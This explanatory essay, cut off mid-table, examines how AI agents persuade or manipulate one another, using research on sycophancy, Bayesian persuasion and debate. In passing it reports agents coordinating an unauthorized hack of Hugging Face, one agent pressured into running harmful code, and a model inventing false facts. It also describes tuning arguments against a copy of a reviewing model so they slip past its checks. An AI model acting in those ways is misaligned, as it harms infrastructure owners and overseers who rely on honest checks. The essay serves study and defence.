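# When an AI Should Be Persuaded by Another AI: Openness to Good Arguments and Resistance to Manipulation

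## Two mistakes an AI can make when another AI argues with it

Language models are AI systems that write text, and developers increasingly have them work with one another. One model may plan a task that another carries out, check a program that another wrote, or bargain with a model acting for someone else. In each case, a model reads messages that could change its conclusions. Some should persuade it because they point out an error it has made. Others come from a sender that is mistaken or stands to gain by misleading it.

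*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) illustrates both mistakes with a trivia question about which singer is the only one to have recorded three James Bond themes. The correct answer is Shirley Bassey. If a model answers Bassey but gives way when its partner says it thinks the answer is Paul McCartney, it has swapped a right answer for a wrong one. If the model instead starts with a hesitant guess of Elton John and its partner says the answer is definitely Bassey, the mistake would be to stand firm.

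Those exchanges are made up, but the same work also includes real ones. In one, two models discuss when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley. One gives the right year, 1931. The other argues for 1998, with a confident story about Rolls-Royce buying the car division of a company called Vickers. A model trained only to accept persuasion then apologises and adopts the wrong date. In another exchange, a model has said that nobody apart from Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. Its partner names Martin Peters, gives the minute of the goal and cites the official match report. In reply, a model trained only to resist persuasion falsely claims that the goal was an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller.

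### How one model comes to read another's words

A language model computes each word from all the text before it, which researchers call the context. The software around the model assembles the context from the developer's instructions, the question, the model's own earlier replies, search results, and anything another model has sent. A new message doesn't change the model's numerical parameters, which are set in training, but it can change the model's answer, because the answer depends on both the parameters and the context. Revising an answer in response to the context is called in-context updating. Models need this ability to summarise a report they have never seen, or to use a search result that contradicts what they learned in training.

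The context can sway a model even when it contains no good reason for the model to change its answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues encountered this when setting up dialogues between two models. If the second model saw the first model's answer before giving its own, it generally adopted that answer, even where it would have answered differently alone. To get real disagreement, the researchers had to make both models answer separately at the start. Longer exchanges give a model more opportunities to be swayed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites findings that persuasion over several turns can change models' stances in various domains.

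Opportunities of this kind are now common. Agents, meaning models that act through tools as well as answer questions, shop in online marketplaces, work in teams modelled on software companies and decide whether to accept pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Some argue opposite sides before a judge, and some write to shared message boards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR (2026) describes an unsanctioned board on which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

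*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) tested how an adviser model affected the choices of six recent models. The adviser knew the right choice and had hidden instructions either to help or to harm. The models had to find a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses; pick the best of several sales listings while avoiding a scam; and choose the one pull request out of four that fixed a security hole. They succeeded about 71 percent of the time without advice, 91 percent with helpful advice, and about 31 percent with harmful advice. Claude Opus 4.8 made both mistakes. Helpful advice raised its average by only 3 points, while harmful advice lowered its score on the website task by 75 points. There were only 24 tasks, four of them in the website set, so the figures for single models are rough, but the average drop from harmful advice is much too large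 to be due to chance.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion in these experiments means using messages to change what another agent believes or does, for better or worse. For a language model, "believes" is shorthand for the answer it gives and acts on. Corrective persuasion moves a model from a wrong answer to a right one, and misleading persuasion does the reverse. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call these positive and negative persuasion. Neither term specifies how the model was persuaded.

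Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving or pressuring the other party, or by bypassing its judgement, instead of giving it reasons it can check. Some writers use "persuasion" in a narrower sense that excludes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and remarks that people often conflate it with manipulation. The wider usage, which includes manipulation, suits experiments better because they record whether an answer changed.

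Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. In one, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, this definition excludes guilt trips and exaggeration, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a looser version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This version still misses a teenager who nags for a new phone, because nagging isn't hidden. In another family, manipulation is trickery, and the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or a bad reason presented as a good one, as Iago does to Othello.

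Pressure accounts count a teenager's nagging as manipulation. On these accounts, manipulation gives someone more to lose by refusing, but not so much that it becomes coercion. A language model has no friendships to lose, but Robinson and colleagues recount a case from the Hugging Face incident that comes close to this kind of pressure. An agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set an artificial six-minute deadline. The first agent took the message as authorization and ran the code, although the message contained only a demand and a time limit, with no information about whether the action was permitted.

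Three examples show where the accounts part company.

In the first case, a coding agent earns a reward whenever a project accepts its changes, and it argues for its own patch with a sound proof that the patch closes a security hole. The listener can fully reason about the argument, has been told nothing false, and loses nothing by refusing. None of the three families of accounts clearly counts this as manipulation, even though the agent's motive is selfish. Two refinements come closer. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, which would fit the agent if it posed as a neutral reviewer. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential and argues that it fails. Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the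 target. This would fit the agent if it used a sound proof only because sound proofs happen to get patches accepted. Even then, the fault would lie with the agent, and the proof would still be sound.

Selected facts are a harder case. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. This doesn't bypass the listener's reasoning, since the listener reasons about what it has heard. But the omission is hidden and produces a false belief about the drug, so it counts as manipulation under both the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, though not under the pressure account. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which selective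 facts persuaded people about as well as falsehoods did. An AI that only checks whether each sentence is true is therefore still open to a method that works about as well as lying.

An AI reviewer might also misread a correct program and argue, in good faith, that it contains a bug. (For a model, good faith might mean that it gives the same verdict when there is nobody to convince.) The argument is false, but the reviewer makes it openly and without pressure. Theorists who see manipulation as a form of trickery disagree about whether this counts. For Claudia Mills and Robert Noggle, manipulators must themselves regard the reasons they offer as bad, so the reviewer is mistaken but not manipulative. Jason Hanna asks only whether the reasons are in fact bad, which would make the reviewer a manipulator without knowing it. Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

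A definition of manipulation that lists deception, pressure and going around judgement follows an approach Joel Rudinow took in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that such lists do not explain what their items have in common, but that seems an acceptable weakness when the aim is to judge messages between AIs. Under this definition, the drug investigator is manipulative, while the selfish coder with a proof and the honest reviewer with a mistake are not. The last two cases matter most for a listener, because whether an argument is good is a separate question from whether the speaker is honest or self-interested.

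### Checking the speaker and checking the message

The philosopher Paul Grice noticed a version of this separation. If somebody tells you there is a seashell in their pocket, your reason for believing it is that they told you, but if they show you the seashell, you don't need to trust them. A logical argument is like showing the seashell. The speaker wants you to accept the conclusion, but as Grice put it, "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker.

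Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, based a theory of human communication on the two kinds of check. People depend on what others tell them, but others' interests rarely match their own exactly. Sperber and colleagues argue that communication could not have stayed worthwhile without epistemic vigilance, their term for the means listeners use to screen what they hear. Listeners check whether the source is competent (has real information on this topic) and benevolent (intends to share it with this audience). They also check the content. Some contents, such as a logical proof, are believable whoever states them, while a contradiction is unbelievable even from a friend. Most claims fall in between, and listeners test them for coherence with what they already believe.

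When someone's claim conflicts with what you believe, the right response depends on how much you trust the speaker and how confident you are in your own belief. If a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner, you dismiss the claim. If you took Gil to be in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct yourself. It is harder to decide when you are confident in both your belief and the speaker, because you have to revise one of those judgments. A model that is fairly sure of its answer faces this problem when a usually reliable partner disagrees.

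Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where people walk close together without fear because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else. They also insist that understanding a message is different from accepting it. A listener may follow an argument as if they were going to agree, and still reject it at the end. Vigilance can even help a speaker who is right, because a listener who weighs reasons is more open to good ones than a listener who rejects testimony outright.

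The evidence so far suggests that language models can also check the content of what they are told, but often don't. Robinson and colleagues asked their models to rate the advised action on a scale from -1 to 1. The ratings averaged -0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, even though harmful advice had misled the same models. Asking for a rating may have prompted scrutiny that the models otherwise skip, which is close to Robinson and colleagues' own explanation. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar gap in six models, which reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. The models sometimes endorsed a source even after flagging the fabrication in their own reasoning.

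### Yielding and holding

Testing for only one of the two mistakes is misleading, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on a test of resistance, and a model that always agrees would get a perfect score on a test of accepting corrections. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied the same pressure to seven models in both situations. The challenger pushed a wrong answer when the model had answered correctly, and the right answer when it had answered incorrectly. In each case the model could keep or change its answer, which gives four outcomes.

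| | The model yields | The model holds |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is right and the other agent is wrong** | Mistake: misleading persuasion succeeds (a "false alarm") | Sound resistance |
| **The model is wrong and the other agent is right** | Corrective persuasion succeeds (a "hit") | Mistake: the model refuses a correction (a "miss") |

The table leaves out some possibilities, such as a model that switches to a third answer, which Basta and colleagues count separately. It also records outcomes but not the reasons for them, so a model that drops a wrong answer because its partner claimed to be a professor still counts as a good outcome.

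A model's place in the table can be summarised with two numbers. Let H be the share of right challenges the model yields to, and F the share of wrong ones. Basta and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory, the statistics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and measure discrimination as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Reluctance to yield is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for a model that gives in easily. A model that yields to 80 percent of right challenges and 20 percent of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of zero. One that yields to 97 percent of each accepts nearly every correction, but its d′ is zero because it cannot tell corrections from errors.

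Real models cover much of this range. Llama 3.3 70B yielded in 96 to 100 percent of conversations, whether the challenger was right or wrong. The two GPT-6 models yielded to a wrong challenger in at most 25 percent, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, the best of nine models on a set of exam questions, kept its right answer only 27 percent of the time after three rounds of misleading persuasion. The set-ups differ too much for these figures to show exactly how much models have changed. The challengers in Basta and colleagues' study were simulated human users who asserted an answer, claimed authority or named a textbook. They never gave an argument, so the results measure how models respond to pressure, not to arguments.

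## How much an argument from an interested speaker is worth

Suppose a model reviewing a change to a program thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the change closes a security hole. The coding agent that wrote the change earns a reward if the project accepts it, and it sends the model an argument that the hole is closed. To update its estimate using Bayes' rule, the model needs to know how likely the agent would be to send such an argument if the hole were closed, and how likely if it were still open.

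### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. When a message arrives,

new odds = old odds × P(message if the claim is true) / P(message if the claim is false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the listener's confidence and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a message neutral when the ratio is exactly 1, because it doesn't change the listener's confidence, whatever they believed before.

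Suppose the coding agent would have a 0.9 probability of producing its argument if the hole were closed and 0.3 if it were open. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the argument raises the odds that the hole is closed from 1/4 to 3/4, and the probability from 20 to about 43 percent. The reviewer should take the argument seriously but still think the claim more likely false than true.

If the coding agent were replaced by a skilled advocate that could argue equally well for either side, both probabilities would be 0.9. The ratio would be 1, and the reviewer should stay at 20 percent, even if the text were word for word the same. This is because the advocate, unlike the coding agent, would have been just as likely to write a convincing argument if the hole were still open.

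A selfish motive doesn't by itself determine how much an argument is worth. An agent that always wants its change accepted but struggles to defend bad changes may send more informative arguments than an honest agent that often misreads programs. As models get better at arguing for false claims, an unchecked argument from an interested model is worth less, and it is worth nothing once the model can argue as convincingly for false claims as for true ones.

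### Taking a speaker's word

The coding agent might report that it has a proof without sending any argument. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to handle such a report. The listener works out how probable the report is from a reliable speaker and from an unreliable one, then averages the two, weighting each by the chance that the speaker is of that kind. The listener does this once assuming the claim is true and once assuming it is false. The ratio of the two results is again a likelihood ratio, so the speaker's reliability needs no separate rule.

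Doubt about the speaker limits how much its report should move the reviewer. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the agent is reliable and says "closed" exactly when the hole is closed, and a 40 percent chance that it answers at random. A report of "closed" then has probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the hole is closed and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is open. The ratio is 4, which raises the reviewer's probability that the hole is closed from 20 to 50 percent. If an unreliable agent always says "closed", as one with a reward at stake might, the ratio drops to 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the reviewer's probability should rise only to 38 percent. The agent can't raise these figures by claiming a better proof or repeating itself, since an unreliable agent could do both.

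People seem to reason roughly like this. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which, for example, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe. Dave cites one experiment or fifty, which he read about either in *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the amount of evidence and the source mattered. Extra experiments also counted for more when they came from *Science*, as the Bayesian account predicts, though this interaction was much weaker than either effect alone. Robinson and colleagues cite later research in which a Bayesian model of the adviser's motives best explained how people weigh advice.

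Language models do less well with sources they cannot look up. An interested speaker can easily invent a citation, so Basta and colleagues reasoned that a vigilant model would be no more likely to give in to an uncheckable citation than to a bare assertion. In their tests, citations made five of seven models more likely to give in and made four worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones. This happened even though the citations were real when the user was right and fabricated when the user was wrong, so recognising a real one could have helped a model judge the challenge.

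### Checking the argument

Unlike a report, an argument has steps the reviewer can check. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 percent of flawed arguments and never rejects a sound one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every argument for a false claim is flawed and every argument for a true claim is sound. If the hole is open, the probability that the coding agent makes its argument and the reviewer finds no flaw is now 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The ratio rises from 3 to 0.9/0.06 = 15, and the reviewer should be 79 percent confident in the agent's claim. For the skilled advocate, the ratio rises from 1 to 5, which gives 56 percent.

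| Probability that the hole is closed, starting from 20% | No check | Check catches 80% of flawed arguments | Check catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (0.9 if closed, 0.3 if open) | 43% | 79% | 99% |
| Skilled advocate (0.9 either way) | 20% | 56% | 96% |

The skilled advocate's argument is worthless without a check, but if the check is nearly perfect, it hardly matters which speaker sent the argument. In between, the speaker still matters a good deal. An 80 percent check makes both arguments much stronger but leaves a 23-point gap between the two speakers, as wide as before. The simplifying assumptions also overstate how much an argument is worth. If half of all arguments for true claims contain a flaw too, the coding agent's argument raises the reviewer's confidence only to 69 percent.

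*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) considers how much a speaker's authority matters once a listener has checked the argument thoroughly. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and the listener sensibly believes the geologist. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, and their references hold up. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist loses most of the advantage. Yudkowsky explains that the truth of a claim produces good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments learns nothing more from it. Similarly, someone who knows the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about whether the pavement is wet from hearing that the sprinkler usually runs at night.

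Yudkowsky adds that the speaker's authority always carries some weight. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and the listener can't make up for that by studying the evidence the speaker mentioned. Judging a step may also take experience that the listener lacks. Some readers of the essay objected that people are poor judges of whether they understand a technical argument well enough to check it. That objection is serious for the reviewer, because a model that estimates it catches 99 percent of flaws but catches only 80 percent will be far too confident in the arguments it passes.

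### Evidence the speaker has selected

Checking each statement doesn't reveal what the speaker left out. Suppose the coding agent has run twelve tests, each of which comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if the hole is closed and 0.4 if it is open. Five were favourable and seven were not. The agent truthfully reports only the five favourable results, with logs.

A reviewer that takes each of the five favourable results at face value multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 five times and goes from 20 percent to about 65 percent. With all twelve results, the seven unfavourable ones would more than cancel the five, and the reviewer would fall to 10 percent. True statements moved the reviewer a long way in the wrong direction because it used the probability that a test comes out favourable, when it needed the probability that an agent looking for favourable tests would find five to show.

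A reviewer who knows that there were twelve tests and that the agent reports every success can infer that the other seven failed, and so can also arrive at 10 percent. Knowing how a speaker selects evidence is therefore a strong defence, but an interested speaker can still gain.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines whether a speaker can benefit from choosing what evidence to gather when the listener is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the speaker is doing. Its example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor must truthfully report the full outcome of the investigation, but can choose how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert.

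The judge initially believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. She wants the correct verdict, so she convicts when guilt is more likely than innocence. By assumption, she also convicts when the two are equally likely. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone. If the investigation settled every case beyond doubt, she would convict 30 percent.

The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imprecise investigation that returns either "guilty" or "innocent". It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and, with some probability x, for an innocent one. The likelihood ratio of a "guilty" result is then 1/x. The judge starts at odds of 3/7, so she convicts if (3/7) × (1/x) is at least 1. This means that x can be as high as 3/7, and the prosecutor chooses that value. The judge then convicts all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, or 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent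 of all defendants, even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

The judge makes no error when she puts the probability of guilt at 50 percent after a "guilty" result and at zero after an "innocent" one. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to her starting estimate of 30 percent, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once the probability reaches 50 percent, so making her more certain than that would not help. The judge gains nothing, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 percent of cases, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the results.

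The same arithmetic applies to the reviewer. If it accepts any change that it thinks is at least 50 percent likely to work, an agent that designs the tests can get up to 40 percent of changes accepted when only 20 percent work. The maximum share accepted is the starting probability divided by the threshold for acting, so a reviewer that insists on 90 percent would accept at most 22 percent. A higher threshold also leads to better evidence. If the judge convicted only at 90 percent, the prosecutor's best investigation would implicate far fewer innocent people, and the judge would be right in about 97 percent of cases. But she would have to keep to her rule and acquit even when guilt looked 60 percent likely. Keeping to such a rule is one reason a listener might resist an argument it cannot fault.

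Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that their assumption about honest reporting is strong, but argue that it roughly fits cases where the law requires disclosure, where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, or where the audience watches the test happen. An agent that picks the test suite would be in a similar position if the platform showed the reviewer every log. A speaker that can't commit to honest reporting never gains more from a rational listener than one that can, so 60 percent is the most the prosecutor could get by any form of communication.

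That ceiling protects only a listener who reasons by Bayes' rule and knows how the speaker chose the investigation. Researchers now run versions of this game with language models. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) prompts one model, as the prosecutor, to reveal evidence strategically and maximise the chance of conviction. It tells the model that receives the evidence to update by Bayes' rule, but a model may not follow this instruction, as the uncheckable citations showed.

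### When speakers have to disclose

Milgrom reached a much more hopeful result by assuming that the listener can tell when the speaker is holding something back. In his model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and earns a commission on what the buyer orders. The salesman may withhold facts or be vague, but he can't state anything false. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own) where the buyer always acts on what he hears.

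The proof is that the salesman can always disclose all the facts, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy makes estimates that are right on average, so they can't be too high either, because there are no low estimates to offset high ones.

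The salesman stays honest because the buyer assumes the worst. If the salesman says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it barely meets it. A reviewer who did the same would treat every missing test result as a failure. A coding agent that passed eight of twelve tests would then show all eight passes, because any it left out would count against it. An agent that passed only five could do no better than show all five.

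This works only if the buyer notices the gap. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and calls this an extreme form of the idea that reports can be verified. If an agent reports five test results and the reviewer doesn't know whether it ran five tests or fifty, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent reported everything or is hiding forty-five failures. Assuming that it is hiding failures would be unfair to agents that ran only five tests.

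The salesman also has to be able to communicate everything without expense or effort. When the buyer can take in only some of the facts, Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the salesman picks the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those he was shown. The buyer isn't fooled, but he doesn't learn all the facts. A model that reads a colleague's two-page summary of a week's work is in much the same position, even if the colleague makes sure each sentence is true.

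A rival speaker can partly replace the listener's scepticism. Suppose a second agent gains if the project rejects the change, and has access to the same twelve test results. It has an incentive to report the seven failures that the coding agent left out. A naive reviewer that just multiplied all the ratios would then reach the correct figure, 10 percent, without considering either agent's motives. This is the basic case for having AI systems debate before a judge, an arrangement researchers have tested in experiments.

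The argument holds only if the rival has the missing evidence, wants the opposite outcome, and can present its case to the reviewer. If both agents earn a reward when the project accepts the change, neither has a reason to mention the failures, so the reviewer can infer very little from the second agent's silence. A rival is also less useful against false arguments than against omissions. A missing test result needs no explanation once someone produces it, but the reviewer may be unable to tell a correct rebuttal from one that is merely clever.

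### Evidence made from the listener's own guess

A speaker can mislead without wanting the listener to reach any particular conclusion, as in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a problem of where evidence comes from. In their analysis, a listener sees some data, forms beliefs, picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to their belief in it, and tells a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and returns examples drawn from the world. Over many rounds, the listener's beliefs settle on the truth, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses considered. A sycophantic chatbot returns examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were right, and the listener, unaware of this, treats them as evidence about the world.

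In that case the listener's beliefs don't improve on average. Suppose p(h) is the listener's current belief in hypothesis h. Averaged over the guesses the listener might make, an example d arrives with probability p(d), the sum of p(d | h)p(h) over all hypotheses. This is how often the listener already expected to see d. After seeing d, the listener's belief in h is p(d | h)p(h)/p(d). To average this over every possible example, we multiply by p(d) and add up the results. The denominator cancels, leaving p(h), the belief the listener started with.

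Each listener nevertheless becomes more and more certain. Take a hundred listeners who all give a claim a 20 percent chance. About 20 will guess that it is true and about 80 that it is false. If each then receives a long run of examples made to fit its guess, the first group will end up almost sure that the claim is true and the second almost sure that it is false. The split will be the same whether or not the claim is true. In terms of the worked example, the real likelihood ratio of every message is 1, because the chatbot would have sent the same thing either way, but the listeners take it to be higher.

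Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated their confidence, and got another example from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. Of those who gave a final answer, 29.5 percent found the rule when the examples were random sets of even numbers, compared with 5.9 percent when they came from the ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction about how to choose them. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 points with the random examples.

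Participants with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, of whom 8.4 percent found the rule. When the chatbot deliberately contradicted each guess, 14.1 percent found it. That was fewer than with random examples, and the advantage over confirming examples was too small to rule out chance. The stakes were low and the listeners were human, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings, but the derivation applies to any listener that treats a repetition of its own view as independent evidence. A model makes this mistake if it shows a partner its answer and counts the partner's agreement as support when the partner has only copied it, as in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' early dialogues.

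*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates listeners who start out 50 percent sure of a claim and talk to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the chatbot panders to the listener's stated opinion with a fixed probability, and otherwise reports a fact at random. Listeners who trusted the chatbot very rarely became at least 99 percent sure of something false when it never pandered. This happened significantly more often when it pandered in a tenth of its replies, and in half of all conversations when it always pandered.

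Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Listeners also did much better when they knew the chatbot might pander and kept estimating how often it did. But when it pandered in 10 to 50 percent of its replies, they still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, the pandering became easy to spot. For these wary listeners, a chatbot that selected facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

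Chandra and colleagues compare this with the prosecutor, who also gains from a listener who knows the strategy. But the harm to wary listeners is small, and probability theory limits it. A listener that starts from even odds and has an accurate picture of the speakers it might meet will become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over those speakers. Most of the danger comes from having the wrong picture of the speaker.

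### What a model in a conversation cannot know

The reviewer in the worked example had every number it needed, but a model in a real conversation usually has little besides the message. It can read the argument, but the likelihood ratio also depends on what the sender would have written if the claim were false, which the model never sees. A record of the sender's past claims would help if somebody had checked them, but many conversations between agents start without one. Even when a record exists, it may no longer apply, because an agent can keep its name while its instructions or underlying model change.

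The model doesn't know its own rate of catching flaws either, and a determined speaker can change that rate. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 percent of flawed arguments, and the skilled advocate can test ten on a copy of the reviewer before sending any. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The advocate can then produce an argument that survives the check almost as reliably for a false claim as for a true one. The likelihood ratio falls back to about 1, and the reviewer should return to its prior of 20 percent. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how often the reviewer will catch arguments selected to get past it.

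A model also can't easily tell how many separate pieces of evidence it has, because messages from agents that worked independently might look the same as messages from agents repeating one analysis. Suppose three agents each send an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they worked independently, the ratios multiply to 27, and the reviewer should raise its confidence from 20 to 87 percent. If all three are repeating one agent's analysis, the combined ratio is still 3, and the reviewer should only go up to 43 percent.

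Some of these unknowns depend on how developers set up the exchange. A platform can log every test an agent runs, including tests the agent doesn't mention. It can also collect each agent's answer before showing that agent the others' answers, and stop an agent from rehearsing its arguments on a copy of the reviewer. The reviewer can ask for the complete log. If the platform confirms that the log exists, a refusal to share it is also evidence.

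## What in another AI's message changes a model's answer

A message from another model usually states an answer and gives reasons for it. It also has a tone and may include a label naming the sender. A careful reader would respond mainly to the reasons they can check and to whatever the label indicates about the sender's reliability. Researchers test what language models respond to by changing one part of the message and keeping the rest the same.

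### What a model does without any message

Models often change their answers even when nothing has tried to persuade them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered exam questions. On the questions where they disagreed, the copies changed 37 percent of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing anyone else's. A study that counted every change as persuasion would therefore greatly overstate how often models persuade each other.

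*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of these studies, includes a control for this. Three copies of a model answer a question separately. In each later round, every copy reads the others' latest responses alongside its own and answers again. In the control, called reflection, each copy goes through the same number of rounds but sees only its own earlier responses. The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

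The benchmark MAD Bench has 2,400 questions, split equally among three categories: knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. On the other 700, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, a changed answer shows influence but doesn't count as an error. Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the questions, and the reference answers to 110 of those don't come from independent human judges.

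### The stated answer and the reasoning

Batra and colleagues measured influence by the odds a model gives to a peer's answer over its own previous one. On Qwen, a message containing only the peers' final answers multiplied those odds by about 1.8. A message with their reasoning but not the line stating the final answer multiplied them by 3.7, and the full message multiplied them by 7. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the sum of the two separate effects. The share was similar for all three kinds of question, and was 60 percent on Gemma.

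Deleting the last line doesn't hide the conclusion, though, because an argument for option B usually makes that conclusion obvious. The 69 percent therefore includes some of the effect of the answer itself, as well as the effect of anything else that comes with a paragraph of reasoning, such as its length and the impression of effort.

Length and apparent effort can influence a model by themselves. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's own earlier rationale can help it keep its answer under pressure, but that filler of the same length that only claims careful thought provides much of the same protection. Persuasive reasoning also doesn't always lead to better answers. Hao and colleagues found 487 cases in which a copy of GPT-4o kept its answer when reconsidering alone and when shown only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer when it could also read their reasoning.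 The copy corrected a mistake in 30 percent of these cases, gave up a right answer in 34 percent, and swapped one wrong answer for another in the rest.

Real reasons do add something to a message's effect. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B exam questions that it answered correctly only some of the time, followed by a note naming an option. Some notes also gave a rationale, which was an explanation of the answer for right options and a false argument for wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had written the false arguments to be as persuasive as possible. In some runs, the model could also see the worked answer it had given earlier.

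| What the model read | Wrong answers corrected by a right note | Right answers lost to a wrong note | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note, earlier answer hidden | 80% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Note with rationale, earlier answer hidden | 95% | 40% | 1.9 |
| Bare note, earlier answer shown | 23% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Note with rationale, earlier answer shown | 71% | 21% | 1.4 |

The last column uses d′, which measures how well a model tells right challenges from wrong ones. Rationales improved d′ when the earlier answer was hidden. When it was shown, they made the model much more likely to change its answer but hardly any better at telling right challenges from wrong ones. The d′ figures are rough, since Ni reports the two rates separately and they include changes the model would have made without a note. The comparison was also uneven, because only the false rationales were written to persuade.

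The effect of an argument also depended on where it appeared. On questions the model otherwise almost never missed, a note with a false rationale produced errors 67 percent of the time when it came just before the question and 40 percent when it came after the answer options. The argument was the same in both places, so its quality can't explain the difference.

### The label and the tone

Batra and colleagues tested the effect of authorship by presenting a peer's response as the model's own earlier opinion and the model's response as the peer's. In a separate experiment, they described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows the effects converted to odds.

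| Change in the label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text instead of another agent's | ×2.1 | ×3.0 | ×3.7 |
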